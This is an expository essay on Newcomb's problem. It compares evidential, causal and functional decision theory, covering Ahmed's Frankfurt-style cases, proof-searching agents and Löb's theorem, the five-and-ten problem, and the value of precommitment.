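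Michael Dummett, whom Viger and colleagues quote, argued that news about the past should guide a choice even though the choice can't alter the past. He distinguished what the agent can say after choosing from what he can say before. In Dummett's version, the opaque box may hold $10,000. After taking only that box, the agent may be entitled to say that he would have got $11,000 by taking both, but Dummett regards this as only a fact about how we use counterfactuals. In Dummett's view, the agent would be a fool to ignore, before choosing, how probable it is that he will get only $1,000 if he takes both.

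Price (2011) observes in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* that causal theorists accept that probability but give priority to their causal beliefs. EDT's modest answer is that choosing now makes a difference to what the agent should believe about the prediction, and that she should act on this difference.

### If the agent already knows her inclination

Some defenders of evidential decision theory (EDT) think a self-aware agent's choice gives her no evidence about the prediction. They extend the tickle defence from the smoking problem to Newcomb's problem, where it would make EDT recommend taking both boxes.

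*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) begins with an agent who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. She knows from the tickle what is in the box, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Real people have no such tickle, but Ellery Eells argued that rational people have a substitute, knowledge of their own beliefs and desires, which he called a "metatickle". Whatever the predictor detected can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, so once she knows these, she already has the evidence that her act would have given her.

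The evidence has to fade almost completely before EDT changes its advice. Let M be the proposition that the million is there. Then

- V(one box) = P(M given one box) × $1,000,000
- V(both boxes) = P(M given both boxes) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff as long as the probability of getting the million if you one-box exceeds the probability if you two-box by more than 0.001. With a 99% accurate predictor, the gap starts at 0.98.

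Brian Skyrms found that deliberation may never close the gap. He applied his model of step-by-step deliberation to a follower of EDT and assumed that the gap shrinks as she becomes sure of what she will do. While she is undecided, the gap is wide and she moves toward taking one box. As she nears certainty, the gap drops below 0.001, two boxes look better, and she moves back. She settles where the gap is exactly 0.001, almost sure that she will take one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She ends up taking both boxes only if she was nearly sure she would at the start.

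Huttegger thinks Skyrms's agent stops deliberating too soon. She stops when the two acts score the same, but her choice would still be evidence about what is in the box, so she has more to learn about herself. In Huttegger's model, she keeps learning about herself even while she is undecided, and the gap between the probability that the box is full if she takes one box and the probability if she takes both keeps closing. She may lean toward one box at first, but once the gap falls below 0.001 she starts to favor taking both, and she ends up certain that she will.

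The predictor may have foreseen this whole deliberation. If the agent's final beliefs and desires settle her choice, and she knows them, she can foresee the choice as well as the predictor can. The defence then succeeds. She takes both boxes, expecting the opaque one to be empty, and it very probably is, because the predictor foresaw her change of mind.

Huttegger accepts that the gap may stay open if the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides. A small gap can be enough for EDT to favour one box. If she thinks the million is 50.2% likely to be there if she takes one box and 50% likely if she takes both, the expected values are $502,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. If the predictor is certainly right, nothing she learns about her inclinations narrows the gap while she might still do either thing, because taking one box would make her certain of the million and taking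 both would make her certain that the box was empty. The gap stays at its maximum until she is sure what she will do, and on Fernandes's account she then has nothing left to decide.

Huttegger says that an agent whose choice depends partly on hidden factors does not act with "integrity". The agent isn't irrational to believe this about herself, but she doubts that her reasons fully explain what she does. Lewis had argued, in reply to Eells, that decision theory should advise such people too, including those who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger answers that we should compare theories by considering how each works for an agent who can apply it fully. That is a fair way to compare EDT with CDT, but it doesn't remove the original problem, because Nozick never says in his story that the agent knows herself as well as the predictor does.

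Frank Ramsey made a broader claim, which Huttegger also discusses. He held that a present choice is never evidence about the past for the person making it, though it may be for everyone else. This would make EDT agree with CDT whatever the predictor knew. It would also require the agent to disregard a record in her own case that she would use to bet on another player.

### If two-boxing is rational, why aren't two-boxers rich?

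One-boxers often appeal to results, as in a case where 1,000 people take one box, 1,000 take both, and a predictor correctly predicts 99% of each group's choices.

| | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Opaque box full** | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,001,000 |
| **Opaque box empty** | 10 people get nothing | 990 people get $1,000 |
| **Average** | $990,000 | $11,000 |

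One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so clever. Gibbard and Harper reply that a good predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis says that two-boxers "were never given any choice about whether to have a million". On this view, comparing the two groups' average winnings means comparing people who had different opportunities, since nearly all the one-boxers faced a full box and nearly all the two-boxers an empty one. Among people whose box had the same contents, those who took both boxes are always $1,000 better off.

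Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the debate as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe complains that Erica's comparison is unfair, and Erica presses her to say what a fair one would be. Chloe can't just answer that we should compare people whose boxes had the same contents. That comparison is fair only if the contents should count as part of each player's starting position, like an inheritance, and one-boxers doubt this because the contents were a response to what the player was going to do.

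Viger and colleagues say that if the goal is to get as much money as possible, the rational act is whatever reliably gets the most. But a two-boxer has the same goal, and she thinks that taking both boxes always gets more, given what is already in them. Everyone agrees that the average winnings are evidence that one-boxers usually choose when the million is in the box. Whether two-boxers have an excuse for getting less depends on whether they could have had the million, which depends on what counts as having an opportunity.

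### Ahmed's four cases

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tests the excuse with an example from the debate about free will. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case in which Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and is ready to make him do it if necessary. Jones does it for his own reasons, and Black never steps in. Frankfurt thought that Jones was responsible for his act even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

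Ahmed uses a version set in the 2008 American presidential election. Jones votes by pressing a button marked M for McCain or O for Obama. He can choose M only if a certain pattern appears in his brain a few seconds beforehand, though the pattern doesn't guarantee that he will. Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that detects the pattern. In each of the four cases, the pattern never appears, Black does nothing, and Jones presses O.

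| Case | What would happen if the chip detected the pattern | What Jones can and can't do |
|---|---|---|
| **F1** | Black would make Jones choose Obama | He can't vote for McCain |
| **F2** | The chip would alert Black, who has no power to interfere | He can vote for McCain |
| **F3** | Black would reset the machine so that both buttons recorded a vote for Obama | He can press M but can't vote for McCain |
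| **F4** | Black would reset a machine that pays out money, so that either button paid an extra $1,000,000 | He can press M but can't press M and miss the million |

In F1, Jones can vote for McCain only if the pattern appears and nobody forces his choice. Black has made sure that these conditions never hold together, and Ahmed thinks this removes Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain. In F2, Black only watches, which doesn't remove that opportunity. In F3, Black leaves Jones free to press M, as in F2, but controls what pressing it would do, so voting for McCain is as impossible as in F1.

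F4 keeps this arrangement but changes the prizes. Pressing O normally pays $1,000, and pressing M normally pays nothing. Jones knows Black's setup. This is a Newcomb problem, where pressing M is like taking one box and pressing O is like taking both. By the time Jones chooses, the pattern either has or hasn't appeared, and O pays $1,000 more either way, so CDT recommends O. EDT recommends M unless Jones thinks the pattern precedes at least 99.9% of presses of O.

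Ahmed then argues as follows:

1. Jones can press M.
2. He can't press M without getting the million.
3. So he can get the million.

Jones pressed O and got $1,000. If the argument is sound, he can't complain that he never had the chance of more.

An obvious objection is that Jones couldn't have pressed M, since the pattern was absent. Ahmed has three replies. The first comes from Daniel Dennett, who thinks that interference by someone else can take away an opportunity but that a person's own earlier brain state doesn't. The second is that Jones could have waited, and the pattern might have appeared later. Third, Ahmed drops the assumption that the pattern is necessary for pressing M and assumes only that it very probably comes first. He thinks Black would still have ensured that Jones can't press M and miss the million. Similarly, a man in a room with a combination lock of 100 million settings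 has no real opportunity to leave, although he might hit on the right number.

Ahmed suggests that the brain-scanning experiment by Soon and colleagues could become a real case of this kind if almost everyone who pressed the left button showed a detectable sign beforehand. The researchers' predictions were far less accurate than that, and the signal they found was too weak to compare to a lock with 100 million settings.

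Another objection is that Newcomb's agent has only two options, while Jones can press M, press O or wait. CDT might tell him to wait in the hope that the pattern appears. Ahmed replies that a follower of CDT would then either wait forever or give up and press O, and would do worse than a follower of EDT either way. Waiting may not help anyway. If a capsule's parachute opens only in the last minute before landing, delaying the descent doesn't make it more likely to open.

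The remaining objection returns to counterfactuals. Suppose that having an opportunity to do something means having an option such that, if you had taken it, you would have done that thing. The standard reading of counterfactuals holds the past fixed. The pattern hadn't appeared, so if Jones had pressed M in F4, he would have got nothing. He could therefore have pressed M and missed the million, and he had no opportunity to get it.

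Ahmed concedes this but points out that the same reading changes the verdict on F1. The pattern hadn't appeared there either, and Black wasn't interfering. If Jones had chosen McCain, he would have voted for McCain, so Black hadn't taken that opportunity away. Ahmed claims only that a philosopher can't hold both that Black deprives Jones of an alternative in F1 and that Jones had no chance of the million in F4, and leaves open which view to give up.

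A two-boxer with no stake in the free-will debate gives up little by saying that Jones could have voted for McCain after all, and she can keep her excuse that she never had a chance of the million. The argument is more awkward for a two-boxer who also relies on the modified version of Frankfurt's examples, in which Black acts on an early sign. To say that Jones has no alternative, she must count Black's readiness to interfere, even though he never interferes. Ahmed suggests that Horgan's backtracking reading may capture this sense of opportunity, in which two-boxers did have a chance of the million.

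Ahmed also questions whether lacking an opportunity in the standard sense is always an excuse. In Frankfurt's original story, Black waits until Jones has made up his mind and would then force him to comply if he had decided otherwise. Jones can't succeed in doing otherwise even on the standard reading, but he still seems responsible for what he does wholeheartedly. Ahmed adds a case from William MacAskill in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the visible box holds a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame anyone who takes both boxes.

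Most people will probably share that reaction, but it is weak evidence against CDT. We may be blaming the person who takes the gum for seeming not to care about the children. A two-boxer who is even slightly unsure that CDT is correct could also leave the gum as a precaution, since she would lose only a stick of gum. She could do so while still believing that her choice has no effect on what is in the box.

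## Does the decision fix the prediction when the predictor has followed the same reasoning?

Horgan's rule needs a reason to treat a reliable predictor differently from a reliable gene. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the reason is that only the predictor models how the agent reasons. Their functional decision theory (FDT) builds this difference into how an agent compares her options.

### Choosing an output

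FDT treats a person's way of deciding as a mathematical function that always returns the same choice given the same beliefs, aims and problem. The agent computes this function when she deliberates, and a predictor that models her accurately computes it too, or something close to it. Under FDT, she should therefore compare what would happen if the function returned "one box" wherever anyone computes it with what would happen if it returned "both boxes".

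Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the idea with an example that has no predictor. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the sums in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. A follower of CDT defects because she can't influence her twin, the twin defects for the same reason, and each gets $1,000. A follower of FDT notices that she and her twin are going through the same reasoning, so both will make whichever choice it leads to. She cooperates, and each gets $1,000,000.

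The twins' choices depend on each other logically, since both follow from the same computation. This relation needn't have a causal origin. If someone found calculators at opposite ends of the universe displaying the same sum, she might suppose that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. The relation is also more than a correlation. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but if the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later defended functional decision theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

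### The three formulas

Each theory scores an act a by the expected value, E, of the outcome, V. They differ in what the agent supposes when she considers the act:

- EDT: E(V given Act = a)
- CDT: E(V given do(Act = a))
- FDT: E(V given do(F = a))

F is the output of the agent's decision function for the problem she faces. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it works on a diagram whose arrows show what depends on what. To calculate do(Act = one box), the agent sets her act to "one box", follows the arrows that lead out of it, and recalculates whatever they reach. She leaves everything else unchanged.

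In the CDT diagram of Newcomb's problem, an arrow leads from the act to the winnings but none leads from the act to the prediction. The probability that the million is there is therefore the same for either act, and taking both boxes scores $1,000 more. In the FDT diagram, arrows lead from F to both the act and the prediction, so setting F changes both, and the prediction determines what is in the box. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, FDT's scores are the same as EDT's, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

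EDT and FDT differ in other cases. Becoming a scholar would be evidence that the man's father carried the gene, which under EDT is a reason against an academic career unless the tickle defence applies. In the FDT diagram, no arrow leads from his decision function to his father's genes, so he should choose the career he prefers.

| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The predictor models the agent's reasoning** | One box | Both | One box |
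| **The predictor uses statistics that the agent doesn't know** | One box | Both | Both |
| **A gene causes both scholarship and disease** | Baseball | Scholarship | Scholarship |

Under FDT, the agent has no causal influence over the past. If a gust of wind pushed her hand toward the second box, neither F nor the prediction would change. She changes F only in her model of the situation, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to notes on scratch paper.

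Someone who follows FDT may be 99% sure that the box is full, because she expects to take only that box. She still doesn't take the other one too, because when she considers taking both, she supposes that her function returns "both", and in that case the predictor has very probably left the box empty.

A causal theorist can object that F's output was never up to her, since a function's output never changes. FDT's defenders can give the compatibilist's answer that the function returns "one box" because of how it evaluates the reasons, and her deliberation is that evaluation. It is harder to say whether she is entitled to treat the prediction as depending on the output, because that means supposing that the function returns something it doesn't.

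### A program that reasons about its own output

A computer program makes the idea more exact. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes agents that evaluate an option by searching for proofs of how much they would gain if their own code selected it. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A simple agent of this kind, A, could face Newcomb's problem as follows:

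1. A has the full code of the game, including its own code and the predictor's.
2. It goes through all proofs up to a fixed length, shortest first. It looks for a proof of "if A returns 'one box', the payoff is x" and a proof of "if A returns 'both', the payoff is y", for some sums x and y.
3. When it has found one of each, it returns the act with the higher payoff.

The predictor reads A's code and works through it to the end, which it can do because the search has a limit. It puts the million in the box if the result is "one box".

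A can give a short proof of the payoff for each choice. If A returns "one box", the predictor, which has worked through the same code, also got "one box" and filled the box, so the payoff is $1,000,000. If A returns "both", the predictor got "both" and left the box empty, so the payoff is $1,000. A compares the two sums and returns "one box". The predictor has already followed these steps, so the box contains the $1,000,000.

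Neither proof establishes what A will return, so A can find both before it decides. The programmer also doesn't have to tell A where the game contains a model of it, because A's search can't prove anything about the payoff without tracing how the predictor uses A's code.

Two programs can also predict each other. DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") is a program that plays games like the one between the twins. It reads the other program's code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If the length limit is high enough, two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, even though each must prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

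The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. By this theorem, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If P has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. DupocBot can prove this if-then statement by reading its own code, so by a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, it can prove P.

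Critch and colleagues published this result in 2022. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) put the theory into a form that the proof-checking software Lean can verify. They also studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their experiments, programs could sustain more cooperation when they had more information, just as a more accurate model strengthens the link between choice and prediction in FDT.

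### Supposing that a function returns something else

If A's code returns "one box", it does so as a matter of logic, and "A returns 'both'" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes the agent as asking "what if f(x) = c?" when in fact f(x) = b. To compare options, the agent has to reason about at least one that is logically impossible.

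If an agent is certain that she won't take both boxes, ordinary probability theory doesn't define the probability that the box is full given that she takes both. This conditional probability is the probability that the box is full and she takes both, divided by the probability that she takes both, which in her case is zero divided by zero. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, avoids the difficulty by considering only agents who are never quite sure what they will do.

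Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that ordinary mathematical reasoning doesn't help either. To show that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction, from which everything follows. By that standard, if the function had returned "both", the opaque box would have been empty and would also have held a million dollars. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and ends up with a world without atoms because the laws of nature depend on mathematics.

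Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Their formula works only if someone supplies a diagram of what depends on F. But they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may well be impossible. Similarly, an agent who hasn't finished deliberating doesn't yet know which of her options is the impossible one.

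That is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it doesn't supply a rule. Schwarz asks what the agent should hold fixed. Suppose her function returns one act in this problem and another in a different problem. If she can't assume that the other output stays the same when she imagines a different output here, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of doing something else on another occasion.

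Schwarz also wonders why the agent must suppose anything impossible when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. This may be enough for Newcomb's problem, because if she had been a different kind of agent all along, the predictor would have examined that agent. It works less well for the twins. If the agent had been different, her twin could still have been just as she actually is, and nothing would link their choices. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reply that the predictor has modelled her actual function, so she would still have to imagine its forecast changing as if that function had behaved differently.

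### The five-and-ten problem

Reasoning badly about impossible options can lead an agent to a plainly worse choice, even without a predictor. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It works like this:

1. Search for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x is greater than y.
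2. If the search finds such a proof, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

If the search is long enough, the program takes the $5. This is unexpected because the program gets whichever bill it takes, so the search would seem bound to fail. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The search will find a proof, and the program will take the $5.
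2. The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because in standard logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this by examining its own code.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a "spurious proof". The program rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the money would yield nothing, and that statement is true only because the program rejects the $10. Further reasoning won't correct the mistake, since the program never takes the $10 and so never observes what it would have received.

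*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a post about a close relative of FDT, credits Benja Fallenstein with discovering the problem. The post constructs an agent that goes wrong because another program gives it a valid proof of this kind. A comment on *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* notes that the other program only has to ignore the natural proofs, and the ones it prefers will come true.

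A could fail in the same way. If it found a proof that taking one box yields nothing and taking both yields $1,000, it would take both. The predictor would have run the same search, found the same proof, and left the box empty. A avoids this only because it tries short proofs first, and the two ordinary proofs about the payoffs are just a few lines long.

But a preference for short proofs isn't a general solution. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that can have 5 for certain or take a gamble. The gamble pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, and 0 otherwise. The agent gambles only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that gambling pays 10.

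Mathematicians have good reason to think that arithmetic is consistent, so the gamble would pay 10. The agent can nevertheless prove "if I gamble, I get 0". It would gamble only if it had proved that gambling pays 10, which would also prove that arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case the gamble pays 0. The agent therefore settles for 5 because of a proof that is valid but a poor guide to what gambling would pay.

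Researchers have also tried to prevent agents from knowing too much about their own choices. One method is the "chicken rule": if an agent proves that it won't perform an act, it immediately performs that act. A proof system that proves only truths can't contain such a proof, because the agent would make the proved statement false. This blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The agent knows that taking the $10 yields $10, so if it could also prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, it could prove that it won't take the $10. The rule has much the same effect as Fernandes's requirement that nobody be certain of her decision while still making it.

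*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds the same fault in agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The corresponding remedy is for the agent to choose at random occasionally, so that it has some evidence of the results of each act. This could lose the agent money in Newcomb's problem, because Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees that the agent will choose at random.

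According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the problem extends beyond these programs. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers commonly represent knowledge and belief with a few standard logics, but Löb's theorem makes those logics inconsistent if an agent can also form sentences about its own reasoning. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid this inconsistency. With either one, FDT would still need a way to tell which consequences of an impossible output are relevant to a choice.

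### An agent that can simulate its predictor

The predictor that faced A had enough time to work through all of A's code. In 2011 the LessWrong user cousin_it considered the reverse situation in *Example decision theory problem*. There the predictor has little time and forecasts the choice by reasoning about the agent's code in general terms. The agent has enough time to run the predictor's entire program and see the forecast before it chooses.

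Suppose the agent treats the simulated forecast as a given fact and picks the better act.

| Simulated forecast | Taking one box pays | Taking both pays | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One box** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both |
| **Both boxes** | $0 | $1,000 | Both |

The agent takes both boxes whatever the simulation shows. The predictor can work this out without running the agent's long computation, so it forecasts "both" and leaves the million-dollar box empty. The agent gets $1,000. If the agent had been too slow to simulate the predictor, it might have reasoned as A did and received the million.

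This agent, like Scriven's, can work out the forecast for itself, but it has no wish to defy it. It does badly because "both" is the only forecast that its way of responding would make true. If it took one box whatever the simulation showed, and the predictor could tell this from its code, the forecast would be "one box". (Choosing one's responses in advance like this is a policy, which raises questions of its own.)

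*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses the proof-searching version of the problem, in which the agent proves that taking one box yields $0 and can't prove that it yields $1,000,000. It treats this as worrying, but allows that two-boxing might be right in that case because the agent can't be sure that the predictor's reasoning is consistent.

It is unclear whether this counts against FDT itself. In principle, an agent with the right diagram would keep the arrow from F to the forecast, since the predictor did reason about its function, and so would take one box even after running the simulation. But a proof-searching agent has no diagram. It relies on what it can prove, and by the time it chooses, it has proved that the box is empty. In comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski acknowledges that formal models of theories like FDT fail on this problem.

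There is some reason to doubt that *Agent Simulates Predictor* is a "fair" problem, a question raised in one of the posts listed on LessWrong's page about it. A predictor with little time can follow a program that returns "one box" straight away, but perhaps not one that returns it after a very long calculation. Two agents that make the same choice could then find different amounts in the box. Still, the result fits what happens to agents who reason only from evidence. Hoang proves that in his version of Newcomb's problem, a player should take both boxes if she thinks the predictor knows no more than she does about how she decides, and one box if she thinks it is close to omniscient.

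### When has a predictor followed the same reasoning?

MacAskill points out that a predictor can succeed without modelling anyone's reasoning. If Scots tended to take one box and English people tended to take both, the predictor would only have to know where someone came from. FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. He thinks most ways of predicting a choice are like this, so FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

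Nationality is an awkward example because people usually know their own. Even EDT recommends both boxes to an agent who knows the facts behind a statistical forecast. The objection has more force if the predictor relies on a fact that the agent doesn't know. Demski accepts that FDT may recommend both boxes in some of these cases, and he doesn't think its defenders should want to take one box against every predictor. He adds that the prediction may still depend somewhat on the decision. Suppose the agent takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If she imagines reasoning her way to one box instead, she may have to imagine those Scots doing the same, which would shift the statistics a little.

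MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. He is probably right about the intuition, and EDT captures more of it than FDT does. But FDT gives the more plausible answer about whether a decision fixes the prediction, because a forecast based on a census would have been the same whatever this agent had concluded.

In practice, she may not know which kind of predictor she faces. Let m be the probability she gives to the claim that it has modelled her reasoning exactly, and suppose that otherwise its forecast would be the same whatever she decided. Under FDT, one-boxing leads by

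m × $999,000 − (1 − m) × $1,000 = m × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

She should take one box if m is greater than 0.1%. So FDT recommends one-boxing in many cases where the predictor probably uses only statistics, as long as there is a small chance that it also follows her reasoning.

The same formula bears on another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines a physical process, like a gene, that both inclines people toward one box and causes the money to be there. He then varies the case step by step, making the process more like a person who examines the agent and forecasts her choice. At some point FDT must switch from two boxes to one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make this difference. Demski answers that any theory comparing scores will change its advice when one score overtakes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that dependence comes in degrees when they describe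 an imperfect model as weakening the link. If so, the switch comes where the two options are about equally good. The objection is stronger if a process either counts as modelling the agent or doesn't.

MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that puts a minus sign in front of every answer where ours has none, and omits it where ours has one. The two calculators run different algorithms if the minus sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, but they run the same algorithm if it marks positive numbers there. The machinery doesn't determine which interpretation is right. He argues that the answer for a predictor likewise depends on how someone chooses to interpret its states, so FDT's advice would depend on that choice too.

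Demski calls this a big challenge. He replies that anyone who thinks a mind is a kind of computation also needs facts about which computations a physical system performs, for instance to say whether an animal is suffering. So other views share FDT's problem, but his reply doesn't solve it. Proof-searching agents avoid part of the problem. DupocBot only has to prove that its opponent will cooperate, not that the opponent runs the same algorithm. But DupocBot starts with the opponent's code, and MacAskill asks which code, if any, a brain or a calculator is running.

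Schwarz grants for the sake of argument that different people can share a decision function, and describes a case in which FDT then gives bad advice. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, his father would probably have had none, and the man wouldn't exist. So FDT recommends that he have children, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that. A commenter objected that the story becomes contradictory if every generation must choose alike, but Schwarz had assumed only that the father probably chose the same way.

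Defenders of FDT can accept this result, since the father's choice does depend on the function in their sense of "depend". Others will take it as evidence that this kind of dependence shouldn't guide a choice when the agent already knows how things turned out. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, published in July 2026, describes the debate as having reached an "impasse" and suggests reading theories like FDT as accounts of commitment.

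## Does a commitment made before the prediction change what is predicted?

Defenders and critics of FDT agree that an agent who hears of the game before the predictor examines her should commit to taking one box then, if she can. CDT supports this because the predictor detects her commitment before making the prediction, so the commitment helps cause the million to be in the box. The commitment also passes the test for causal influence, because if someone had undone it before the predictor looked, the predictor would have made a different prediction.

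A precommitment is an earlier step that makes a later act certain or more likely. Binding is the strongest kind. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes it as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan. He calls it uncontroversial that someone who can do this before the prediction should bind herself to taking one box. But he adds that she won't decide anything when she reaches the boxes. In his view, nobody can rationally decide to take one box, though a rational person may end up taking one because she bound herself earlier.

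### Sending a program to play

In the simplest example of binding, the agent writes a program to play for her. It returns either "one box" or "both", and she can't change it after submitting it. Before the program runs, a careful reader works out from the code what it will return, and fills the opaque box only if that is "one box". A program that returns "one box" earns her $1,000,000 and one that returns "both" earns her $1,000, so even a convinced two-boxer will submit a one-boxing program.

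She can do so without giving up CDT. She is choosing which program to submit, and the submission causes the reader's forecast.

Suppose the program will play many rounds. In some, the reader fills the box based on a forecast from the code, and in others, somebody fills it at random. The program learns which kind of round it is in before it answers. The best code takes one box in the forecast rounds and both boxes in the random rounds. A program that always took one box would forgo $1,000 in every random round.

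The example depends on the rule that she can't edit the code. If she could edit it after the reader had read it, she would make it return "both" for the extra $1,000, and a reader who expected this would leave the box empty whatever the code returned. Cooperation between two copies of DupocBot depends on the same rule, since neither author can replace their program after the other program has read it.

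Some people infer that a human player also makes her real decision before the brain scan and merely carries it out at the boxes. This is the no-choice view again, and the compatibilist can reply as before that her act still depends on her deliberation. The program's author chooses before anyone has forecast her choice, an advantage the human player may lack.

### What binding is worth at each moment

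Suppose someone offers the agent a device that will make her take one box. She follows CDT and knows that without the device she will take both. Let b be the probability that the million will be there if she accepts the device, and n the probability that it will be there if she refuses. The most she should pay is the difference between what she expects in the two cases:

b × $1,000,000 − (n × $1,000,000 + $1,000) = (b − n) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

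The device costs her the visible $1,000, so it is worth having only if it raises her chance of getting the million by more than 0.1 percentage points.

| When she gets the offer | Million is there if she is bound (b) | Million is there if she isn't (n) | Value of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before an infallible prediction** | 100% | 0% | $999,000 |
| **Before a 99% accurate prediction** | 99% | 1% | $979,000 |
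| **After the prediction** | Same as n | Same as b | −$1,000 |

The second row assumes that the predictor foresees a bound person's choice as accurately as a free person's. Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing is $979,000 higher than that of two-boxing at any time. CDT gives the same figure only before the prediction, when binding oneself to one-box still causes the predictor to fill the box.

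After the prediction, the device can't change b or n. A follower of CDT would then pay up to $1,000 to avoid the same device that she would have bought for a fortune the day before. (With an infallible predictor, this price has the same weakness as the dominance argument, since one of the two outcomes it compares can't happen.)

A commitment can come too late to influence the prediction even if the box is still empty. Suppose the predictor scans her brain on Monday evening, fills the box on Tuesday, and lets her choose on Wednesday. If she buys a device early on Tuesday to bind herself to a choice, the purchase cannot influence a prediction based on Monday's scan. The scan may well have revealed that she would buy the device, but then her earlier state influenced the prediction, not the purchase.

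What if she doesn't know whether the scan has taken place? Let s be the probability that it is still to come, and suppose that the predictor is infallible. The device is then worth

s × $999,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000 = s × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

She should accept a free device if there is more than a 0.1% chance that she is in time. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, treats the problem as a game between the agent and a superior being in which she is similarly unsure who moves first. She takes one box if her confidence in the being, measured by the probability she gives to the order of moves, is above a threshold, and both boxes otherwise.

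It is harder to price a device years in advance, before she has heard of any predictor. One might expect it to be worth a little, since it would help if she ever met Newcomb's predictor and make no difference otherwise. Schwarz thinks this is a mistake, and describes a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge to show why. It has the same two boxes, but a demon puts the million in the opaque one only if she works out that the player would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge game. Someone who has bound herself to one box in the original gets $1,000 from it, while an ordinary two-boxer gets $1,001,000. If N is the chance of meeting an infallible Newcomb predictor and R the chance of meeting an infallible demon, the device is worth

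N × $999,000 − R × $1,000,000.

If the two are equally likely, she is slightly better off without the commitment. She can't avoid this by limiting her commitment to one-boxing to Newcomb's problem, because the demon penalises exactly that. A commenter replied that vengeful demons are rare, whereas people often reward those they judge trustworthy, so one-boxers will do better in everyday life. Schwarz answered that people also care about morality, their reputation and each other, which can give them reasons to cooperate without such a commitment. Whether committing this far in advance leaves her worse off therefore depends on what sort of world she expects to live in, which decision theory can't determine.

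### One problem or two?

Simon Burgess's 2004 account of Newcomb's problem fits these prices. He divides the problem into two stages, separated by the moment when the predictor has gathered the information it will use. According to lecture slides by Vishal Johnson that quote his conclusion, Burgess advises anyone in the first stage to commit to one box and anyone in the second to take both. The chooser can influence whether the predictor puts the million in the box only during the first stage.

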